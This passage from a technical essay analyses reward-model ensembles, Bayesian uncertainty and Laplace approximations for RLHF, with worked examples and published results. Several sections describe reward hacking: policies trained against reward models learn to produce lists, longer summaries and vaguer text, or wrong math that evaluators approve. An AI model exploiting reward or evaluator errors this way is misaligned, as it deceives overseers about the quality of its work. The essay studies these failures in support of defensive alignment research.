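Each member's solution is θ = v(Σxy′/σ² + θ₀/s²), where v = 1/(Σx²/σ² + 1/s²). Across many members, the mean is v(Σxy/σ² + m/s²) and the variance is v²(Σx²/σ² + 1/s²), which equals v. These are the mean and variance of the exact posterior, so each member is a draw from it.

The method needs all of its steps. If the members differ only in their starting values, and the engineer fits each one to the same measurements without the pull towards θ₀, they all reach the same θ, and the spread is zero however little data there is. Bootstrap weights of 2 or 0 do better, because with plenty of measurements they give a standard deviation close to σ/√(Σx²), the value for a flat prior. But every member is still a straight line through the origin, so adding members will not reveal the friction.

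The exact result requires a model that is linear in its parameters, and neural networks are not. However, the output of a very wide network changes almost linearly with its weights during training, and He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to compare ensembles with Gaussian processes. At infinite width, a network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process with some kernel K. A different kernel Θ, the neural tangent kernel, describes how fitting the output at one input changes the output at another. If a member starts as the function f₀ and trains to convergence on values y at inputs X, with squared error as its loss, it ends as

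f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

If f₀ were a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, this would be an exact draw from the posterior for noiseless data. But f₀ has kernel K, which contains only the final layer's contribution to Θ. The ordinary ensemble starts with one kernel and learns with another, so its spread is not that of a Gaussian process posterior.

Suppose we have one noiseless measurement. K gives every output a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 between the outputs at the measured input and a new input, while Θ gives a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1.2. The posterior variance at the new input is 0.36 with K as the prior kernel and 1.28 with Θ. The ordinary ensemble gives 0.40. He and colleagues prove that the ordinary ensemble's variance always lies between the other two, while its mean is the same as under Θ. Someone who regards Θ as the right prior should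 therefore consider the ensemble overconfident.

There are two ways to restore the match. Training only the final layer gives draws from the posterior with kernel K, and adding a suitable fixed random function to each member gives draws from the posterior with kernel Θ. He and colleagues tested the second method on flight delays, training on the earliest 700,000 records of 2008. It did slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble on flights soon after the training period and better on later ones, where the data had shifted. It also made fewer confident errors when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mix of digits and images from another dataset, but it had no clear advantage of this kind on a harder pair of image datasets.

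Reward models satisfy few of the theory's conditions. They have finite width, they learn from a cross-entropy loss, and fine-tuning can change their internal features, which are fixed in the theory. Worse, their weights do not start out random. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, only the final layer differs at the start, so every member begins as a linear function of the same pretrained features. If two answers have identical features, each member initially gives both the same score. Fine-tuning may or may not separate the two scores later. The spread of such an ensemble's scores is a heuristic measure of uncertainty, and only experiments can show how good it is.

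### Choosing which summaries to label

Gleave and Irving used small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The summaries and human judgments came from earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues. Gleave and Irving trained the reward models on 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, validated them on 33,083 and tested them on 50,719. They also used 2,284 comparisons of summaries of news articles to test the models on text from another source. Trained on all the data, the reward models agreed with the human labels on 61% to 65% of the Reddit test comparisons and 59% to 66% of the news comparisons, with the largest model best on both. Their probabilities were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with more parameters and more data.

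To test the epistemic part, they used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. This choice matters because labelling is slow. They estimated that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 careful comparisons. If the ensemble's variance shows where the reward model lacks knowledge, then labelling high-variance comparisons should improve the model more than labelling random ones.

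The 417-million-parameter ensemble could choose 4,096 comparisons from the Reddit training set. For each choice the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that a rule ranked as most informative. Gleave and Irving tried three rules:

- **Variance** picks the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary most.
- **Thompson sampling** picks an ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
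- **Uncertainty sampling** picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, without asking why it is close.

Over five random seeds, none of them significantly beat random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on the news articles.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured comparisons on which people disagree, where any one label is mostly noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is only half right. The information a label gives about the reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first option. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so a near coin-toss is the most informative comparison to label if the reward difference is poorly known, but not worth labelling if the difference is already known to be near zero. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish these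 cases. Selecting comparisons by ensemble variance is supposed to, so its failure is more surprising, especially since Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar rule helped in about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks.

Active learning is an indirect test, however. The variance might be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, or it might be a good measure that the selection rule uses badly. The comparisons might also all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random selection.

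### A labeller with known probabilities

To check the variance directly, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true label probabilities, just as a simulated coverage check needs known parameters. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and checked whether high variance coincided with large error.

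The ensemble's variance correlated only weakly with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36, the highest value reported, with 42. It rose modestly with the size of the reward model. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so the paper concludes that the variance explains at most 13% of the variation in error (strictly, in the rank of the error).

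Whether a rank correlation of 0.36 is poor depends on how much the true uncertainty varies across comparisons. Even an exact posterior would not reach 1, because a large variance allows a large error without guaranteeing one. Suppose an exact normal posterior gave half of the comparisons twice the standard deviation of the other half. A short calculation gives a rank correlation of about 0.35 between its variance and the size of its errors, or about 0.51 if the standard deviations differed by a factor of three. So 0.36 is a bad score if some comparisons are far more uncertain than others, but quite a good one if they are all similar, in which case active learning would have little to gain anyway. The oracle test makes poor uncertainty estimates a plausible reason for the failure of active learning, but it doesn't establish that they caused it.

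The test also favors the ensemble in one respect, because it does not count mistakes that the ensemble shares with the oracle, which is itself a reward model trained on the same kind of data.

Gleave and Irving's suggestion that thousands of members might be enough, which they base on the rise with ensemble size, looks optimistic. For normally distributed predictions, a variance estimated from three members has a relative error of about 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members. Some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 therefore probably came from measuring the same variance more precisely, and adding members beyond 42 would bring little more of that benefit.

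The good calibration of the average prediction is quite compatible with all this. Here is an invented ensemble of two members, which predicts 0.7 on average for each of 400 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Members' probabilities | Variance | True probability | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
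| 100 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People prefer the first answer in 70 + 70 + 90 + 50 = 280 of the 400 comparisons on average, or 70%, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated (its ECE is zero). The errors in the last two rows cancel in the calibration measure because one prediction is too low and the other too high. But the ensemble's variance does not help predict its errors. Half of the high-variance comparisons have an error of 0.2, and so do half of the others. In the last row, for example, both members predict 0.7 although people are evenly split. An active learner that labels the high-variance comparisons will therefore find errors as often as one that picks at random.

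Gleave and Irving conjectured that their ensembles did badly because every member was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained weights, so members that start from the same weights also stay close to each other. They expected that several smaller language models, pretrained separately, might give better uncertainty estimates than one large model. They did not train any to test this, but Eisenstein and colleagues compared shared and separate pretraining the following year.

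They also warn that their setup may underestimate the benefit of active learning. The algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative. Judging summaries is also a narrow task, so a random sample may already cover most of what there is to learn.

### Active learning since 2022

The null result came from small models and one task, but it recurred with larger models. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same Reddit and news data with a much larger, 7-billion-parameter language model. They froze the model and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This is 0.024 for two members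 that predict 0.6 and 0.8, and zero for members that agree. Choosing by this measure alone was again no better than random on the Reddit test set, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. It did help on the news articles.

Melo and colleagues offer repeated prompts as an explanation instead of shared pretraining. The Reddit pool contains only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so many comparisons concern the same post. An algorithm that picks a whole batch by uncertainty alone will pick several near-copies of one difficult case, and once one is labelled, the rest add less information. Only about 70% of the prompts in such a batch were distinct. When they added a term that rewards variety among the prompts, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit and 68% fewer on the news articles. In their ablations, the uncertainty term also appeared to contribute to this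 gain. The variance may therefore have been more useful than the 2022 experiment suggested, although Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16 random comparisons at a time, which should already have limited the repetition.

Results from 2025 were more favourable. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies reward models that score each step of a solution and reports that ensemble disagreement and the uncertainty of a single prediction complement each other. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) replaced the ensemble with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the final layer. With 1,400 labels, their best setting reached 0.597 accuracy, compared with 0.561 for randomly chosen pairs.

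That gain is an average over three runs of a language model with only 70 million parameters, and the labels came from another reward model instead of human annotators. In a single longer run with 3,500 labels, random pairs scored 0.549, lower than with 1,400 labels, which suggests a lot of noise. The best score in that run, 0.635, came from choosing the second answer of each pair for its high predicted score, while choosing it for its uncertainty gave 0.587. The posterior still helped to pick the first answer, but Cercola and colleagues' results are better evidence for comparing strong answers than for seeking out uncertain ones.

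*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in a related setting, where developers train the language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random choice and took about 20 times as long per update. It did prevent occasional collapses in general ability in one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. But the selection rule used the entropy of the model's answers and the gap between their implied rewards, neither of which isolates epistemic uncertainty. The study is therefore better evidence about the strength of random sampling than about ensembles.

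In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for concentrating labels on comparisons where the interval for the reward difference includes zero, rather than on those with the highest uncertainty. A 95% interval from 1 to 5 is wide but leaves little doubt about which answer is better, whereas with a narrow interval from −0.2 to 0.3, either answer could be better. They report better accuracy per label than earlier methods on both real and synthetic data. If they are right, selecting comparisons by variance could fail even if the variance were estimated perfectly. Their guarantees, however, assume that the true reward difference is a linear function of known features.

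In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) let their algorithms choose pairs of answers from 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. This partly addresses Gleave and Irving's worry about fixed pairs. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated the rewards and their uncertainties, and a language model judged the chosen pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset and measured its improvement over a starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

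| How the pair is chosen | Improvement |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty about which answer is better | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 0.224 |
| One answer likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 0.312 |
| Largest gap in quality that the ensemble considers plausible | 0.339 |
| Best and worst after the judge has scored all 30 | 0.318 |

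Melikidze and colleagues count differences below 0.02 as noise, so choosing by uncertainty was not clearly better than choosing at random. When they fine-tuned language models directly on the same pairs, choosing by uncertainty was clearly worse, with an average gain of 0.016 on four other benchmarks compared with 0.046 for random choice. The rules that did well select for a large difference in quality, almost the opposite of Zhao and Jun's near-ties. The most successful rule uses the ensemble's spread by taking an optimistic reward for one answer and a pessimistic reward for the other. The last rule in the table does nearly as well without an uncertainty estimate, but it requires the judge to score every answer.

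## Ensembles that differ in their pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained 15 language models to test Gleave and Irving's conjecture that shared pretraining makes reward models too alike. They used Google's T5 design and trained five models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) on C4, a large collection of web text. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

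Two of the tasks use human comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies in a dialogue. In the third, the reward model learns from labels on single examples to predict whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 reward models on held-out data, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | Factual consistency |
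|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

A developer who looked only at these accuracies would have little reason to prefer any of the 25 models to another.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The models look much less interchangeable when they pick the best of 16 answers. This table shows how often two reward models of the same size pick the same answer. Two models picking at random would agree 6% of the time.

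| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Gleave and Irving were right that shared pretraining makes reward models more alike. But the effect is weaker in the larger models, where changing only the fine-tuning seed changes the chosen answer almost half the time.

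Some of this disagreement could be harmless, since two of the 16 answers may be about equally good, but not all of it appears to be. When a 3-billion-parameter model picks the summary it scores highest out of 64, its score for that summary is on average 2.21 higher than for a random one. The gain is 1.96 when other models with the same pretraining score the chosen summaries, and 1.68 when models with different pretraining do. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappears when a separately pretrained model does the scoring, compared with a fifth at 220 million parameters.

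Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and procedure determine how a reward model behaves on familiar examples but not on unfamiliar ones, where its behaviour depends on the random seed. Similarly, the measurements of the machine with friction did not determine its behaviour at higher effort.

Reinforcement learning widens the disagreement. The developer adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers, and subtracts from the score a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting model to limit how far it moves. (This λ is not the one that multiplies the variance.) During training on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a small λ, because the language model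 was learning to produce what one particular reward model scores highly. The correlation was also lower for pairs with different pretraining.

### Combining five scores

An ensemble gives several scores for each answer, and the developer has to combine them into one. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table applies these rules to answers A and B from the earlier uncertainty penalty example, and to a third invented answer, C.

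| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 5, 4, 1, 1, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Only the mean ranks B above A, because high scores from two members are enough to raise it. Those scores don't raise the median, nor does the single low score for C pull it down, whereas under the minimum that one score is enough to reject C. Which treatment of C is right depends on whether the low score reflects a real flaw in the answer or an error by that member. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation are conservative rules, based on the assumption that disagreement is a reason for caution.

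Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models, ensembles of five with the same pretraining, and ensembles of five with different pretraining. As a judge, they fine-tuned a still larger T5 model on the same data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this judge scores the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the language model. The win rates below are under the mean rule, for the best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 replies.

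| Task | Parameters per member | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

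Ensembles with separate pretraining do better than those with shared pretraining in every row of the table, by at most four percentage points. A single larger reward model often does better than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters. Five models of 220 million parameters have 1.1 billion in total, but one model of 770 million does clearly better on summaries and slightly better on dialogue. Five models of 770 million do about as well as one of 3 billion on summaries and slightly better on dialogue.

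The plain mean was usually the best rule. For separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on dialogue, and taking the minimum lowered it further. The conservative rules had a small advantage only with the smallest models on summaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging away the members' individual errors, which needs no uncertainty estimate, and using the spread between members added little or nothing.

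The ensembles had a larger effect in reinforcement learning, which searches further. This table gives the judge's average score on the dialogue task with 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| KL penalty λ | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

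With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, scores collapse for the single model and the ensemble with shared pretraining, while the separately pretrained ensemble loses about a third of its best score. At λ = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the separately pretrained ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64 but raised the other ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24. The paper gives no error bars for these runs, so the contrast may be noise. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, scores did not collapse at any of these penalties.

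The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have made some of the same mistakes. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a large language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge which answers were better. It also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models, although its judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for best-of-n on dialogue. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's.

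### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the language models had learned to write. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the model's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post, though the human data only slightly favours longer summaries and more copying. When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

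Training against the individual members mostly produced the same habits. If all five members score an answer 4, the mean, median and minimum are all 4 and the standard deviation is zero. If the answer is bad, no rule for combining the scores can reveal it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. In a simple version of their model, member j gives an answer the score

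q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error common to all members and uⱼ is that member's own error. If these errors are independent and there are J members, the variance of the error in the mean score is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected variance across the members is

Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The common error does not appear in the second formula. With Var(c) = Var(u) = 1 and five members, the error variance is 1.2 and the expected spread is 0.8. If Var(c) rises to 4, the error variance rises to 4.2 and the spread is still 0.8. Adding members reduces the error variance only slightly, because even with infinitely many it would still equal Var(c).

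Afrin and Shihab also bound how far best-of-n overstates the quality of the chosen answer. If the errors are normal, the average overstatement is at most √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. The first few members of an ensemble bring most of the improvement. When the error the members share and each member's own error both have variance 1, and n = 64, the bound is 4.1 for one reward model, 3.2 for five and 3.0 for ten, and it approaches 2.9 as more are added.

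The members' scores can never identify the common error, because if q increases by any function h of the answer and c decreases by the same function, every score stays the same. Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration has the same difficulty, since a change in δ can always offset a change in θ. In both cases the missing information has to come from outside, such as from knowledge of friction or an answer key. A better judge is useful only if it does not share the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2 may have revealed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge because it shared fewer of those errors.

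Separately pretrained reward models make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same comparisons, and these five also share an architecture and a corpus. Language models from different developers differ more, and reward models built on them can inherit some of their differences in values. Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest a geometric reason. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data supports both judgments, but far from the data they may all extrapolate in the same way. For example, if longer summaries are slightly better in the data, every member can learn that length is good, and the data contains no very long summaries to correct this. The variance of a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, by contrast, grows with distance from the data whether or not the candidate functions share a trend.

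More varied evaluators can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school math problems, using the judgments of several models as the reward. Accuracy, checked against known answers rather than by a judge, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The language model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong.

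### The strongest case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward and used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training comparisons.

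They also sampled many more answers per prompt in best-of-n than Eisenstein and colleagues did, up to 12,500. The bound on the KL divergence is 8.4 for 12,500 answers and 3.2 for 64. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final true reward over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. As the number of answers grew, the true reward never began to fall under the minimum rule or the variance penalty, and it fell under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

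In reinforcement learning, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably. The conservative rules needed a penalty of only 0.01, with no notable loss of performance. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. These advantages persisted across dataset sizes and across reward models from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and most reasonable weights on the variance worked.

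Coste and colleagues also tracked the spread during training, and their results are some of the best evidence that it contains useful information. With noisy labels, the variance across members rose about 2.5 times when the language model maximised the mean reward, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the language model drifted towards answers on which the members disagreed. Penalising the variance largely prevented this and gave a higher true reward.

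### Why the conclusions differ

The source of the labels is probably the main reason. Coste and colleagues define good answers as those that the 7-billion-parameter model scores highly. If that model overrates lists or long answers, an ensemble that learns to do the same counts as correct, so the experiment can't detect the failure. Their label noise also differs from human error. A random flip is as likely to favour the shorter answer as the longer one, so it gives the members no systematic mistake to learn. In Afrin and Shihab's notation, the experiment has a lot of uⱼ and little c, and ensembles work best under those conditions.

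Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that they tested both ensembles that differ in pretraining and ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning, while Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. This difference can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, because they got their good results with the weaker kind of ensemble. Separate pretraining might have improved those results further.

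What each group looked for matters more. Coste and colleagues mainly judged success by whether the true reward kept rising. Eisenstein and colleagues did too, but they found the shared errors by measuring the length of the outputs and counting the lists and numbers in them. Repeating those measurements on Coste and colleagues' language models might well reveal similar patterns.

The two groups may disagree about the best rule because of differences in model size, label noise and search length. Small reward models trained on noisy labels have large individual errors, and a search through 12,500 answers is likely to find them, so a conservative rule has more to correct. With 64 answers and larger models, averaging may be enough. Conservative rules had a small advantage for Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest models on summaries, which fits this explanation, but neither group varied all three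 factors together.

### Cheaper members, and members forced apart

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers, so later work has mostly tried to get useful ensembles from a single pretrained model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the members share one network and differ only in their final linear layers. An ensemble of three such layers reduced overoptimisation compared with one reward model, in experiments where a larger reward model scored the outputs.

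Another option is to give each member its own LoRA adapters. The developer freezes a d × d weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. When r is much smaller than d, an adapter often has less than 1% as many weights as the model. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that ordinary ensembles of this kind measured uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too similar.

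Zhai and colleagues address this by rewarding differences between members during training. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. Its rank is at most r if the members are identical, but can reach Nr if they are unrelated. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they maximise the sum of the matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two members with one row of length 1 each, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. They report that the resulting ensembles quantify uncertainty well and that penalising the ensembles' standard deviation was crucial in reducing overoptimisation.

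However, it is unclear what this standard deviation measures. In their loss, the comparisons constrain only the average of the members' rewards. Two members that put the difference between two answers at 3 and −1 fit a comparison exactly as well as two that both put it at 1, even though the first two disagree about which answer is better. The developer also sets the strength of the diversity term, so the spread depends on that setting as well as on how much the data leaves open. Zhai and colleagues evaluate the reward models with ECE, which is weak evidence about the spread. Nothing in the method makes the spread correspond to that of a posterior, though it may still be a useful penalty.

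*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, as independently trained on the same data with the same settings. Across four parts of the RewardBench benchmark, the ten scores for a preferred answer had an average variance above 4. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, and a reward difference of 2 is enough to turn an even choice into an 88% preference. The difference in score between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially across the models, so their scores differed by more than added constants.

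The appendix describes much more limited independence between the ensemble members. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model, then added nine more final layers, froze everything else and trained the ten layers together. Only 20,480 weights differ between the members, and each member gives the same score to two answers with the same internal features. Some of the remaining variation between members may also have little to do with the data. The final layers had 2,060 training steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. With an optimiser such as AdamW, which they used for the first model, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step, so by about 0.02 at most over the whole run. Random starting weights in a layer of this size are typically about as large, so much of the initial randomness could have survived training. The proof by He and colleagues that training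 only the final layer gives posterior draws requires training to convergence.

Banerjee and colleagues used these variances to train GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. In 80 runs they used an ordinary KL penalty, and in another 80 they multiplied the penalty for each answer by the ensemble's variance. When scored by a larger reward model, 29% of the ordinary runs did worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted runs, and the average scores were about the same. The difference may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the uncertainty estimate. If the variances for GPT-2's answers were also around 4, the weighted penalty was about four times as strong as the ordinary one, which by itself would make the results less variable. A constant penalty of the same average strength would separate the two explanations, but the main experiments do not include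 one. The accompanying theory assumes that each answer's error is independent noise around the true reward, which rules out shared errors.

A single reward model may also be enough for this kind of caution. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest change to the final layer's weights that would move an answer's score from one side of its prompt's average to the other. Answers that need only a small change get less influence on training. In most settings this achieved a higher win rate than the alternatives they tested, including Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. The judge was again a larger reward model, so the comparison can't show which method better avoids errors that the judge shares.

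## A Laplace approximation over adapter weights

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model, whereas an ensemble needs several. It measures how quickly the model's fit to the data gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values. The data leave a weight uncertain if it can change a lot without making the fit much worse. Like physical calibration, the method combines a prior with a likelihood, and it produces an approximate posterior.

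### From trained weights to a posterior

Let θ be the vector of weights and D the training comparisons. The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and precision α, where precision is one divided by the variance. Up to a constant, the log posterior is then

L(θ) = log p(D | θ) − (α/2)‖θ‖².

The first step is to find the weights θ̂ that maximise L. Ordinary training does this if it includes weight decay, a term in the loss that pulls the weights towards zero. The second step approximates L near θ̂ by a Taylor expansion. The slope is zero at a maximum, so the first-order term disappears and leaves

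L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂),

where H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of −L at θ̂. Taking the exponential turns this into a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. For the machine with friction and its straight-line simulator, L is exactly quadratic without δ, so the result would be the exact posterior. For a reward model it is only an approximation.

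Each comparison adds to the curvature. Let p be the model's probability that the first answer wins, and let g be the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the weights. The second derivative of the loss then contains p(1 − p)ggᵀ and another term that can be negative, which could lead to negative variances. Most implementations avoid this by averaging over both possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The troublesome term then cancels, and

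H = Σ p(1 − p) ggᵀ + αI,

where the sum runs over the comparisons and I is the identity matrix.

The last step turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about rewards. Near θ̂, the reward of an answer changes by about Jᵀ(θ − θ̂), where J is the gradient of that answer's reward. Because this change is linear in the weights and the weights are normally distributed, the reward is also normal. Its mean is still the original score, and its variance is Λ = JᵀΣJ. One could instead sample weights from the posterior and run the network with each sample, but *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which the linear version worked better.

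### Ten comparisons and two weights

Suppose a reward model has one weight w, equal to the difference in reward between answers A and B. People compare the two answers ten times and prefer A eight times. With α = 1,

L(w) = 8 log σ(w) + 2 log σ(−w) − w²/2.

The slope, 8 − 10σ(w) − w, is zero at w ≈ 0.90, where σ(w) is 0.71. Without the prior, the best fit would be w = 1.39, where σ(w) is 0.80. The curvature at w ≈ 0.90 is 10 × 0.71 × 0.29 + 1 = 3.06, so the standard deviation is 1/√3.06 = 0.57.

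Because there is only one weight, we can compute the exact posterior on a grid and compare it with the Laplace approximation. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The probability that people actually prefer B is 4.9% under the exact posterior and 5.8% under the Laplace approximation, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

The approximation can also be badly wrong. If A wins all ten comparisons and α is 0.01, the posterior peaks at w = 5.2 and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of 4.0, so the approximation gives a 9.5% chance that people prefer B. The exact posterior has a mean of 9.8 and puts that chance at about 0.002%. A symmetric curve cannot match both sides of the peak because the likelihood falls steeply as w gets small but is almost flat for large w.

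We now add a second weight v that affects none of the compared answers. The data add nothing to its curvature, so its precision is just α. The table gives the approximate posterior mean of each weight, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Weight and data | α = 1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| w, 8 wins in 10 | 0.90 (0.57) | 1.38 (0.79) |
| w, 800 wins in 1,000 | 1.38 (0.08) | 1.39 (0.08) |
| v, either dataset | 0 (1) | 0 (10) |

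With more comparisons, the prior on w becomes irrelevant, but the comparisons give no information about v. Suppose an unusual answer beats B by w + v/2. After a thousand comparisons, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.51 with the first prior and 5.0 with the second. The data are the same in both cases, so the tenfold change comes entirely from the choice of prior.

An engineer with one well-measured constant is in a much more comfortable position. With 91 measurements of the machine and no discrepancy term, the standard deviation of its efficiency was 0.012. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 changes that figure by less than 0.01%, and a wider prior changes it even less. (The prior becomes important again once the engineer adds δ, as the choice of lengthscale showed.)

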